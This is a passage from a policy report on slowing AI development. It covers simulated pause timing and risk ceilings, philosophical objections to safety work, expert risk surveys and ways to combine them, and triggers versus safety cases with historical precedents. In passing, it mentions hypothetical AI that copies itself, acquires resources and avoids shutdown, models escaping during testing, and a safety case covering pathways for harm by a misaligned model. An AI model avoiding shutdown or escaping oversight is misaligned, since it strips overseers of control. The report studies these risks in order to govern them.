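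The 75% starting risk is much higher than many forecasts, so Gan reran the scenario with lower starting risks, lowering the ceiling in the same proportion each time. The required productivities stayed at 0.57 and 0.69 because the ratio between the final hazard and the ceiling had not changed. The table adds two calculations that use the same scaling: the risk remaining after learning first at a productivity of 0.69, and the minimum learning time if the ceiling stayed at 0.0492.

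| Risk at full speed | Ceiling in Gan's rerun, per month | Risk left by learning first | Minimum learning time if the ceiling stayed at 0.0492 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.0492 | 8% | 17.2 months |
| 25% | 0.0102 | 1.7% | 10.5 months |
| 10% | 0.0037 | 0.6% | 6.2 months |
| 5% | 0.0018 | 0.3% | 3.2 months |

People who disagree about how large the danger is can agree on whether a promise is feasible, but only if they want to reduce the danger by the same factor. If they instead want to reduce it to the same absolute level, the less worried person will find that level much easier to reach.

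The delay can still be worthwhile at the lower starting risks. Under the break-even rule, cutting the risk from 5% to 0.3% justifies giving up as much as 4.7% of the value of success. Under Bostrom's assumptions, a year's delay loses about 2.5% of that value, so even someone who starts at 5% could accept it, provided the research was as productive as the table assumes.

### When to pause

If later development repeats its original path, an extra month of safety research lowers total hazard by

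(knowledge gained × hazard still ahead) − hazard of standing still.

At the start of the scenario, the benefit is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117, out of a total hazard of 1.386. It shrinks as the remaining danger falls and the current model becomes more dangerous. At the usual level of safety research, it turns negative shortly before month 16.

Like Bostrom, the AI Futures Project thinks slowing down late is worth more than slowing down early, because smarter models can help with alignment. Gan tests this idea with a 12-month pause in which the compute for capability research moves to safety research. In some versions, stronger models make safety research up to three times as productive, or half of what researchers learn from the first model no longer applies to the last.

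| Productivity with the strongest models | Early knowledge that still applies | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk if it starts in the best month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting helps noticeably only when both changes occur together, and then by about three percentage points. Starting too late can be much worse. A pause that began after month 16.7 would raise the risk in the version with neither change. The second half of the climb takes only the last three months, so a government aiming for a late pause would have little time to recognise the right moment. The AI Futures Project warns that by the time people agree that the Automated Coder has arrived, developers may have passed more dangerous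 milestones.

Irving's "phase shift" is the best reason to doubt this case for starting early. If almost nothing learned from weaker systems applied to stronger ones, an early pause would achieve much less than the table shows, and Gan doesn't test a loss greater than half.

A ceiling on the hazard also limits when a pause can start, because a pause cannot undo an earlier violation. In the version with both changes, no start date allows a 12-month pause of this kind to meet the scenario's ceiling. If the ceiling were about three times as high, the pause would have to start between months 13.5 and 15.8. People would learn too little from an earlier pause to protect the final models, and a later one would start after the hazard had passed the ceiling.

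Even supporters of serious restraint disagree about when it should begin. Members of the AI Futures Project give median dates for the Automated Coder from 2027 to 2030. They agree on aggressive pacing from roughly that point, but some think it would clearly help today, while others expect little or no benefit from starting now. All favour starting moderate trials now so that regulators gain experience.

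### Comparing the options

Rules that fix how companies use compute also fix the dates of development, so the risk depends on how productive safety research turns out to be. A risk ceiling instead fixes the risk, and the delay depends on that productivity. In Gan's simulation, the ceiling delays development by 12 months if safety research has the fitted productivity, 25 months if it is half as productive, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive.

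The next table shows each rule adjusted so that no level of capability arrives more than a year late. The changes are in percentage points, from a starting risk of 75%.

| Rule | Fitted productivity | A quarter of it |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum compute shares | −58.6 | −15.3 |
| Pause, with the freed compute going to safety | −54.8 | −20.8 |
| Pause, with all compute going to customers | −12.3 | −6.4 |
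| Risk ceiling | −10.5 | +24.5 |
| Older models for AI research | −6.8 | +12.1 |

The two best rules move a lot of compute into safety research early. The ceiling slows development mainly near the end, when models are most dangerous to operate, so if the research is weak, the developer may spend extra months at high risk and gain little from them.

This is a poor result for risk limits, the option that the AI Futures Project considers ideal, but it comes partly from Gan's setup. The group expected risk limits to bring the risk down to 40%, but the ceiling in his simulation leaves it at 64.5%. His simulated developer can respond only by slowing down and moving compute to safety. It can't withdraw a misaligned model or switch to a safer design, the responses the group most wants to encourage. The table is stronger evidence for early safety research than against risk limits.

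### Could safety work make failure worse?

Some philosophers doubt that safety work helps at all. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI safety*, describe a climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will let her climb higher before she falls, so a friend who wants to limit her injuries should refuse. Their argument about AI has the same form:

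1. A safety failure will certainly occur. They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected result.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at the first failure.
4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

It follows that people shouldn't provide the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, since the reasoning seems sound but the conclusion is hard to believe.

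Failure isn't certain, and in Gan's scenario safety research makes it unlikely. But making it somewhat less likely may not be enough. Suppose that without safety work an early failure would certainly kill 10,000 people, and that with safety work any failure would come later and kill a million. Safety work would then save lives on average only if it reduced the chance of failure to below 1%.

Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that safety can improve so much. Every safeguard relies on fallible people or devices. Near-perfect safety requires ever greater precision, while doing damage requires none. Even if safety and danger grew at the same rate, a brief imbalance could be disastrous once AI was powerful enough.

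The point about precision directly challenges Gan's model, in which every halving of the hazard takes 2.9 months. If each took 30% longer than the one before, the minimum learning time would be about 36 months instead of 17.2, and no policy could keep both promises. But this doesn't show that failure is certain. In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc (2025) similarly argues that a related paper, *AI Survival Stories*, fails to show that very powerful AI systems would enter into destructive conflict with humanity. In their reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne defend their doubts about alignment, including the claim that AI systems will form goals that conflict with people's.

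Another reply is that developers might carry on after an early disaster and reach the dangerous level anyway, in which case withholding safety measures would only add one disaster to another. Cappelen and colleagues answer that if chalk makes one climb worse, it makes every climb worse. That works for separate climbs, but not if the climber gets up after a small fall and continues towards the same summit. They concede that the effect of safety measures is complicated when a final catastrophe is coming regardless, and add that apparent safety could bring the catastrophe forward by attracting investment.

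The argument also applies to some safety measures much better than others. Under the LessWrong post *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, a commenter objected that the chalk example badly fits the main measure many people propose, which is to pause or halt development. A halt keeps the climber where she is. Cappelen and colleagues themselves mention bans on some AI research and restrictions on hardware as possible consequences of their argument. A pause to prepare for further development, such as Gan's year of learning, is more like chalk, because it is meant to let developers go higher. Someone who thought failure at the top was certain should therefore oppose resuming the climb, however productive the year had been.

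## How much expert agreement is needed

Gan's results depend on how large the danger is and how fast researchers can reduce it, and experts disagree about both. A government may not need to wait for them to agree, because people whose estimates of the danger differ widely can still want the same policy.

### Agreeing on a policy

Suppose a delay of about seven months would remove a fifth of the risk of catastrophe and 1.5% of the value of success, which is roughly the loss that Bostrom's assumptions imply. Under the break-even rule, anyone who puts the risk above 7.1% should support the delay. If three experts agree that the delay would remove a fifth of the risk, those who put the risk at 8% and 80% should both support it, while one who puts it at 6% should oppose it, even though her estimate is very close to 8%.

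A more effective measure can win over people who think the danger is small. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, asks what a non-expert should do with such widely varying risk estimates. One reader replied that risks of 2% and 17% call for much the same policy, which is to cut the risk by a few orders of magnitude. The reader would be right if the seven-month delay could cut a 2% risk to 0.02%, because that would justify giving up almost 2% of the value of success. If the delay removed only a fifth of the risk, someone who estimates the risk at 2% and someone who estimates it at 17% should vote differently.

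Public statements often record agreement on priorities but not on probabilities. In 2023 hundreds of researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a single sentence that ranks the danger with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Someone who put the risk at 1% could sign it and still oppose every form of restraint. The employees of AI companies who signed the July 2026 letter ask more specifically for tools to slow development, but they do not call for a pause, as Shivam points out in *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*. Amodei and Pachocki could both sign that letter without agreeing on when anyone should use the tools.

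### What the surveys found

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the longest series of surveys. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists four rounds, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, all of people who had published at leading AI venues. The question newspapers quote most is how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". It sets no deadline. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the 1,321 researchers who answered it in 2023 gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

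The next round was held in December 2024 but not published until September 2026. The median doubled to 10%, while the mean rose by only about two points, to 18.3%. People tend to answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so a fairly small change of opinion can move the median from one to the other.

Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations for that round, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%. They numbered about 760, less than 4% of those invited. If worried researchers were twice as likely as others to reply, the true share would be about 34%. The 51% figure could also be too low, because the leading companies now publish less at these venues and their staff are probably underrepresented.

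Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises the framing of the extinction question. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that researchers answered four versions of the question in 2023, with a median of 5% on three and 10% on the other. The result is therefore unlikely to come from the phrasing of a single version, though all four could share a bias. Wording does matter elsewhere in the survey. In the 2024 round, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation, the date was 2098.

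Other surveys define the bad outcome differently. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as examples of a catastrophe, and a recession could cause losses of that size. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked about the deaths of at least 10% of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed by the publication Cybernews favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced development. Cybernews questioned 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 39.2% wanted to slow down, 15.7% wanted a temporary halt, and 25.5% wanted to keep the present pace,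 but it gives no response rate. Even if Cybernews had chosen its respondents at random, the true share in favour of slowing or stopping could be from about 45% to 65%.

| Survey | Who answered | Outcome in the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2022 | AI experts and superforecasters | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | Middle half of experts 0.25–12%; superforecasters' median 0.38% |
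| AI Impacts, October 2023 | 1,321 researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 1,580 researchers in the whole survey | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Delphi study, late 2025 | 272 experts | For example, a million deaths or $100 billion lost within five years | Above 10% for 18 of 24 risks |
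| Cybernews, October 2026 | 103 researchers | AI catastrophe this century | Over 40% of respondents gave at least 10% |

The Cybernews respondents agreed more about the pace of development than about the reason for changing it. Only 20.4% named misaligned AI as the main danger of the next ten years, while 37.9% named deliberate misuse and 28.2% named wider effects such as concentrated power. Almost half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. A slowdown could therefore have majority support among researchers even if most of them rejected the takeover argument.

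But that majority might split over the details. Someone worried about misuse may want limits on release, which would do little about a model that escapes during testing. Support also varies with the question. Tech Brew (2025) reports that when a 2025 survey asked researchers whether AI should develop as quickly as possible, 40% said no and 29% said yes. Saying no is a weaker position than wanting a slowdown, because a person can reject maximum speed and be content with the current pace.

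### Why forecasters disagree

The Forecasting Research Institute has also studied whether better information would bring the two sides together. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues had 22 people who disagreed about AI risk discuss the arguments. The concerned group, who were experts, gave a median 20% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Neither group moved much towards the other after the discussion.

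Both groups then looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether evaluators would find an AI that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap by about one percentage point.

The groups were much closer about the distant future. Sceptics gave a 30% chance of severe harm from AI, including extinction, over the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. Much of the dispute was therefore about when the harm would happen and how bad it would be. Someone who expects serious trouble in 300 years has little reason to support a pause today but might want institutions that could impose one later.

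Sceptics of extinction risk do not necessarily expect AI to improve slowly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly surveys of experts and the public. The Institute asked participants when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median answers of 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. If superforecasters still consider extinction unlikely, it is probably not because they expect slow progress on this kind of task.

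Twenty-two people chosen because they disagreed can't represent the whole field. But the study supports Irving's prediction that the dispute will outlast the decision, even though the forecasters were trying to find evidence that would end the dispute. Their estimates also fall on opposite sides of the 7.1% threshold, so they would disagree about the seven-month delay as well as the risk.

### Combining estimates

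A government may want a single number from advisers who disagree. If one puts the risk at 20% and the other at 1%, the ordinary average is 10.5%. Another common method uses odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The odds are 0.25 for the first adviser and about 0.0101 for the second. Their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is

√(0.25 × 0.0101) ≈ 0.0503.

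This corresponds to a probability of 0.0503/1.0503, or about 4.8%. The two methods lead to opposite conclusions about the seven-month delay, because 10.5% is above the 7.1% threshold and 4.8% is below it.

Suppose one adviser puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and another puts it at 1%. Averaging the estimates suits a government that thinks one adviser is right but can't tell which. If each has a 50% chance of being right, the chance of catastrophe is 10.5%. Taking the geometric mean of the odds handles new evidence more consistently. If a test result doubles both advisers' odds, their estimates rise to 33.3% and 2.0%, which average 17.7%. But if the government averages the original estimates first and then doubles the odds, it gets 19.0%. With the geometric mean, it gets 9.1% in either order.

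Extreme opinions affect the two methods differently. If the more optimistic adviser said 0.01% instead of 1%, the average would fall only to 10.0%, but the geometric mean of the odds would fall to 0.5%. If an adviser said exactly zero, the geometric mean would be zero, whatever anyone else believed. The average gives high estimates a lot of influence, which is why the mean in the 2024 survey was almost twice the median. For the two groups in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the average of the medians is about 10% and the geometric mean is 1.7%.

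Both methods can go wrong when advisers have separate evidence. If two researchers each start with a 10% estimate of the risk, and each runs an independent experiment that raises their own estimate to 20%, someone who saw both results should conclude that the risk is 36%, higher than either researcher thinks. If they had both read about the same experiment instead, the right estimate would be 20%. Agreement is therefore stronger evidence when people reach it independently.

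*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) provides an extreme example of dependence between opinions. Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models from 33 developers. He warns that their answers probably echo their training data, which includes published polls of experts. If so, the 241 answers add almost nothing to those polls. Human experts who have read the same few books and papers may also provide less independent evidence than their number suggests.

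### When equally informed people disagree

Experts themselves have to decide whether to change their minds when a colleague disagrees. Philosophers use the term "epistemic peer" for someone who has the same evidence and is equally skilled at judging it.

The philosopher Adam Elga defends the equal weight view, on which you should give a peer's opinion as much weight as your own. David Christensen illustrates the idea with two friends who divide a restaurant bill in their heads and get $43 and $45. Neither has reason to think the other made the mistake, so both should become less confident.

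Thomas Kelly originally argued that if two friends split a bill and get different answers, the one who did the sum correctly may keep hers, because the numbers on the bill supported it all along. He later gave the disagreement itself some weight, alongside the original evidence. Jennifer Lackey argues that the right response depends on how well supported the belief was to begin with. If one friend says that each person owes more than the entire bill, the other can safely conclude that the friend has made a mistake. Permissivists think the same evidence can reasonably support more than one level of confidence in a claim, so two experts might disagree without either having made a mistake.

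Nobody can settle a dispute about AI risk by rechecking the sum, as diners can with a restaurant bill. The experts also disagree about related questions, such as whether models have goals and how much an argument can prove without data. Elga accepts that people who disagree about so many related questions may have reason not to regard each other as peers. Christensen limits this by requiring people to judge a colleague's reliability without relying on the reasoning in dispute, since otherwise anyone could dismiss all critics simply because they disagree.

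Under the equal weight view, the participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's study should have moved their estimates closer together unless they had independent reasons to trust their own side more. Under Kelly's original view, one group may have been right to keep its estimates. A minister who can't tell which group reasoned correctly would still need a way to combine the two groups' estimates.

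She should ask for those estimates before the experts consult each other. If they have already compromised, their estimates will differ less than their own reasoning supports, and combining them will count the most influential experts' views several times. After collecting the estimates, she can let the experts discuss their arguments and then ask again, because discussion can expose mistakes.

### Who the experts are and what they gain

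Surveys and interviews can produce very different results depending on who takes part. The audience at a public Harvard event about AI risk answered an adapted version of the AI Impacts question before the speakers began. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a mean of 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers in 2023. People who attend such an event are probably more worried than average, though the wording and date also differed.

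Palisade Research, a non-profit, published interviews with twelve current and former employees of leading AI companies, including Irving. It recruited them through its own contacts and admits that safety teams are overrepresented, according to Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. People often join a safety team because they already think AI is dangerous, so their concern partly explains why they became experts. Selection can work in the other direction across the wider field. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about what AI can achieve. People who think a technology will kill may also decline to work on it.

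Few people are experts on every step of the takeover argument. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with doctorates in both microbiology and computer science, told Scripps News in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that an attempt to build a deadly virus would more likely fail, because the sequence, temperature and order of steps all have to be right. His expertise makes this a serious objection to one route to extinction, but the objection has little bearing on a takeover through hacking. In the same report, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, objected that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, a standard that would also exclude a confident claim that superintelligence will be safe.

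Forecasts can also depend on what forecasters expect governments to do. Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk at 70% within three years, but only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown, according to *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Someone who agreed with him about that case, but thought a slowdown was 90% likely and would cut the risk to 5%, would put the overall risk at 11.5%. A reader of Hanania's essay pointed out that if some forecasts are low because the forecasters expect governments to intervene, they are not evidence that intervention is unnecessary. Surveys would be more useful to governments if they asked for the risk with and without a particular restraint.

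Money is a reason to be suspicious of both sides. Companies that want to keep building have an interest in low estimates of the risk. But The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown* quotes National Review's suspicion that Amodei and Altman would profit from rules that entrenched their companies "as virtual utilities". The Financial Times took the opposite view of the same appeals, arguing that the world should listen when executives who have competed so hard want to slow down. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told Palisade's interviewers that people should be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her. Hanania's essay carried an advertisement from Mechanize, an AI firm looking for engineers.

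Conflicts of interest weaken a bare estimate more than an argument. If a researcher who puts the risk at 2% owns shares in an AI company, readers have reason to trust her estimate less, but they can still check her reasons. Most of these estimates are opinions with no model behind them, so a government can't check them that way and depends heavily on the honesty and diversity of the people it asks.

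### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would end only with "broad scientific consensus" that developers can proceed "safely and controllably", and with "strong public buy-in". *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) lists Hinton, his fellow AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak among the signatories. Two of the paper's authors work at the Institute.

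The proposal is what this report calls a moratorium, and the Statement doesn't specify whose agreement would end it. Suppose "safely" meant a risk of no more than 1%, and "consensus" meant 90% of AI researchers. In the 2024 survey, the lowest quarter of estimates were 1% or less, so agreement would fall far short of 90%. A little over 10% of researchers could keep the moratorium in force. However, the survey was about future AI in general, and many researchers might change their minds at once if there were a convincing proof that one particular design was safe.

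If a government instead required consensus on the danger before imposing a ban, the same opinions would allow development to continue, because only about a quarter of the respondents put the risk at 25% or more. As long as experts remain divided, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof and little on the experts' estimates.

A regulator could try to avoid a veto by ending the moratorium once a panel's combined estimate fell below 1%. But each member's power would depend on how the estimates were combined. With an ordinary average, two members out of 100 could block development by saying 50%, even if the other 98 said zero. With the geometric mean of the odds, ten members who said one in a million could outweigh ninety who said 2%, because the combined figure would be about 0.75%. Using the median would prevent both, but would let development go ahead even if 49 members expected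 a disaster. Whichever method the regulator chose, companies and governments would have a strong reason to influence who sat on the panel.

The public condition lets people decide what risk they are willing to accept, even though most can't judge whether a safety method works. If scientists agreed that the risk was 3%, the public could still refuse it. This addresses Häggström's complaint about consent.

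Polls suggest most Americans want caution. Roussel and colleagues cite polling by the Institute, supported by a Reuters/Ipsos poll, in which 64% said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. In a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, 55% thought slowing AI development would be good and 13% thought it would be bad, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The rest, about a third, were unsure or didn't answer.

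Public support for restraining AI depends on the measure proposed. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Yet 68% of likely voters backed a bill to pause advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. The pollster asked about both measures in one question, so the result can't show how many people wanted the ban itself.

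It is also unclear which public has to agree. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* reports a poll in the United States, Canada and four European countries, where 45% to 51% preferred a pause and 30% to 40% preferred to continue. Those six countries contain about 8% of the world's population, but everyone else would share the risk.

Many critics object to the ban itself more than to its conditions. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that a country that stopped alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It notes that the head of Alibaba announced a plan for superintelligence, with more than $53 billion in investment, shortly after the Statement appeared. Others repeat the objection about surveillance. *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the entrepreneur Max Hodak, who said in November 2026 that a ban on training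 would need "an exhaustive surveillance state". Even if scientists agreed about the danger, both objections would remain, because someone who puts the risk at 80% could still believe that a ban would fail or that enforcing it would be intolerable.

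## What evidence has been enough to halt a technology

Most estimates of AI risk are opinions, so a government or company may prefer to act on evidence from the systems themselves. It then has to decide how much evidence is enough, and what to do when the evidence is unclear. The evening before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in January 1986, engineers warned that cold weather might make its booster rocket seals fail. They couldn't prove it, and managers approved the launch. The same data would have stopped the launch if managers had required proof that the seals would hold.

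### Triggers and safety cases

Under a trigger rule, developers may keep working until someone finds a danger named in advance. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form: if a model has capability X, its developer must have safeguards Y in place, and will delay development or release if they aren't ready. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to make sure customers couldn't easily get that help. People can accept this rule even if they disagree about whether such a model is coming soon, because the rule restrains nobody until one arrives. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by a non-profit that tests AI models, counts twelve companies that had published policies for evaluating and reducing severe risks.

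A safety case shifts the burden of proof to developers, who must wait until they can make a good enough argument that their system is safe. Anthropic thinks that a mathematical guarantee is probably out of reach, but that a safety case should ideally put an upper limit on the chance of catastrophe. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI companies did. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to training as well as release, so a developer would have to explain why a system is safe enough to build.

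*Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* describes how one team wrote a safety case. They listed nine pathways by which a misaligned model might cause harm and made a few dozen small claims about how the model behaved and what the monitoring would catch. For each pathway, they wrote a couple of pages on why the evidence showed the risk was low. A reader can check small claims more easily than a few sweeping ones. But the safety case can be wrong even if every claim in it is true, because the list may omit a dangerous pathway.

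### Missed dangers and needless halts

A regulator's choice between a trigger and a safety case matters mainly when test results are unclear, because a developer could then continue under a trigger but not under a safety case. The table uses invented numbers for 1,000 models, of which 100 would cause a catastrophe.

| Result of the tests | Dangerous models | Safe models | Under a trigger | Under a safety case |
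|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear sign of danger | 60 | 20 | Halt | Halt |
| Unclear | 35 | 380 | Continue | Halt |
| Clear evidence of safety | 5 | 500 | Continue | Continue |

The trigger misses 40 dangerous models and halts 20 safe ones, while the safety case misses 5 and halts 400. The safety case therefore stops 35 more dangerous models but also halts 380 more safe ones. It is the better standard if the benefit of stopping a dangerous model is more than about 11 times the loss from halting a safe one (380/35). If only 10 of the 1,000 models were dangerous and the tests were equally accurate, the benefit would have to be more than about 119 times the loss.

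Suppose a halt lasts seven months, reduces the value of success by 1.5%, and gives developers enough time to fix a dangerous model. Halting a dangerous model then gains about 66 times as much as halting a safe one loses. Two regulators who agree completely about the tests can still need different standards if they disagree about how many models are dangerous. A regulator who thinks 10% are dangerous should demand a safety case, which requires developers to show that a model is safe before they proceed. One who thinks 1% are dangerous should use a trigger, which halts development only when there is evidence of danger.

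Both standards can also fail in ways the table leaves out. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. An official inquiry found that its safety case was full of errors, and that the people responsible had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. A developer who wants to launch an AI system is also tempted to assume that it is safe.

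Triggers for halting development depend on someone choosing the right finding in advance. In *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) objects that companies give little justification for their numerical thresholds, and that several models together might cause a catastrophe that testers would not foresee by examining any one of them. She also wants a way to hold developers accountable when they wrongly class a dangerous model as safe. Without that accountability, a company bears the whole loss from halting needlessly but shares the loss from a missed danger with everyone else.

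### Four precedents

Scientists and governments have faced similar choices about other technologies. They halted some of the work in three of the four cases below.

| Case | Evidence at the time | Who decided | What stopped | What ended the halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Arguments about possible harm; no known accident | Leading biologists | Some experiments, voluntarily | Agreed laboratory precautions |
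| Gain-of-function research, 2014–17 | Arguments, and accidents in other laboratory work | US government | New federal funding for some virus research | A review procedure for new proposals |
| Large Hadron Collider | Speculative arguments for disaster, and physicists' replies | CERN, the laboratory that built it | Nothing | No halt to end |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | A well-tested theory, and ozone loss of disputed cause | Governments, by treaty | Part of the production of certain chemicals, later nearly all of it | Still in force |

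By 1974 biologists had learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. Although nobody was known to have fallen ill as a result, Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone some experiments, including those that put DNA from tumour viruses into bacteria. They admitted that the risks were possible but had not been demonstrated. The pause lasted about seven months, until a conference at Asilomar in California in February 1975.

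The scientists at Asilomar agreed on precautions without settling how dangerous the experiments were. The precautions became stricter as the suspected danger rose and included using weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. The scientists continued to rule out the most worrying experiments. US authorities relaxed their rules from the late 1970s as evidence of safety accumulated. Asilomar is an encouraging precedent for anyone who shares Irving's view that the disputes about AI will stay open, because the scientists ended the pause without first agreeing about the risk. But they could do so only because they had a safeguard that worked even if the pessimists were right. AI developers have no comparable safeguard for a system more intelligent than its supervisors.

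The biologists were also a small group with little money at stake. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* says Asilomar did much to keep research from outpacing people's understanding of its risks, but warns that commercial rivals rarely hold back as scientists sometimes do.

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities. Some of it makes viruses more contagious to help scientists prepare for a pandemic. In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for work that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious among mammals, and asked researchers with other funding to join the pause. Critics had argued for years that an enhanced virus might escape from a laboratory. The government acted after a series of accidents in federal laboratories that summer. None of the accidents involved an enhanced virus,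 so they were not direct evidence about the disputed experiments, but they weakened the assumption that careful laboratories don't make mistakes.

The experts disagreed as widely as they do about AI. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity researcher Thomas Inglesby estimated that each year a laboratory did this kind of work on influenza carried a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of causing a pandemic. Ron Fouchier, a virologist who did such experiments, replied that he would expect one less than once in billions of years. The estimates differed by a factor of at least 100,000, and three years of study did not reconcile them. The government let 10 of the 21 affected projects continue in the meantime, which suggests that the original halt was broader than necessary. In December 2017 it resumed funding under a new procedure, in which officials reviewed the risks and benefits of each worrying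 proposal.

Critics of the Large Hadron Collider, which began operating in 2008, feared that colliding particles might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists first answered that a black hole so small should evaporate at once, but nobody had observed one evaporate. They added that cosmic rays, which are particles from space, hit the Earth with even more energy and have done no damage. Critics replied that a black hole made by a cosmic ray would fly straight through the planet, while one made in the collider might move slowly enough to stay. The physicists then pointed to very dense stars, which cosmic rays also hit. These stars would stop even fast black holes, and they have survived for billions of years. Courts in the United States and Germany rejected attempts to stop the machine.

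The review was in effect a safety case, although CERN's own physicists wrote much of it. They could point to cosmic rays, which had already produced more extreme collisions in nature without destroying the Earth or other planets. AI developers have no comparable evidence about superintelligence, and if Irving's "phase shift" is real, results from weaker AI systems can't provide it.

The Montreal Protocol restricts chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans, chiefly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would release chlorine high in the atmosphere and destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, seven years before British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Researchers still disagreed about the cause of the hole when governments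 signed the treaty in September 1987. Two weeks later, researchers released the strongest evidence against CFCs, which they had gathered on flights over Antarctica.

Governments at first agreed only to halve CFC production by the end of the twentieth century. They also agreed to review the science at least every four years, and after the first review they decided to phase CFCs out completely. This let them act early on limited evidence and tighten the rules when better evidence arrived. It worked partly because manufacturers could develop substitutes and because ozone damage builds up slowly and heals once the chlorine is gone. A government that started with a mild restriction on AI might have no chance to correct it.

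### When the argument itself is wrong

The collider dispute also raises the question of how far to trust a very small risk estimate. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that physicists never published odds for a black-hole disaster, but that Michelangelo Mangano, who helped write CERN's safety review, once spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Any human argument has a far greater chance than that of being wrong.

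Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure is really the chance of disaster if the argument for it is sound. The theory may be wrong, the model may leave something out, or someone may have made a mistake in the calculation. The full probability is

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed).

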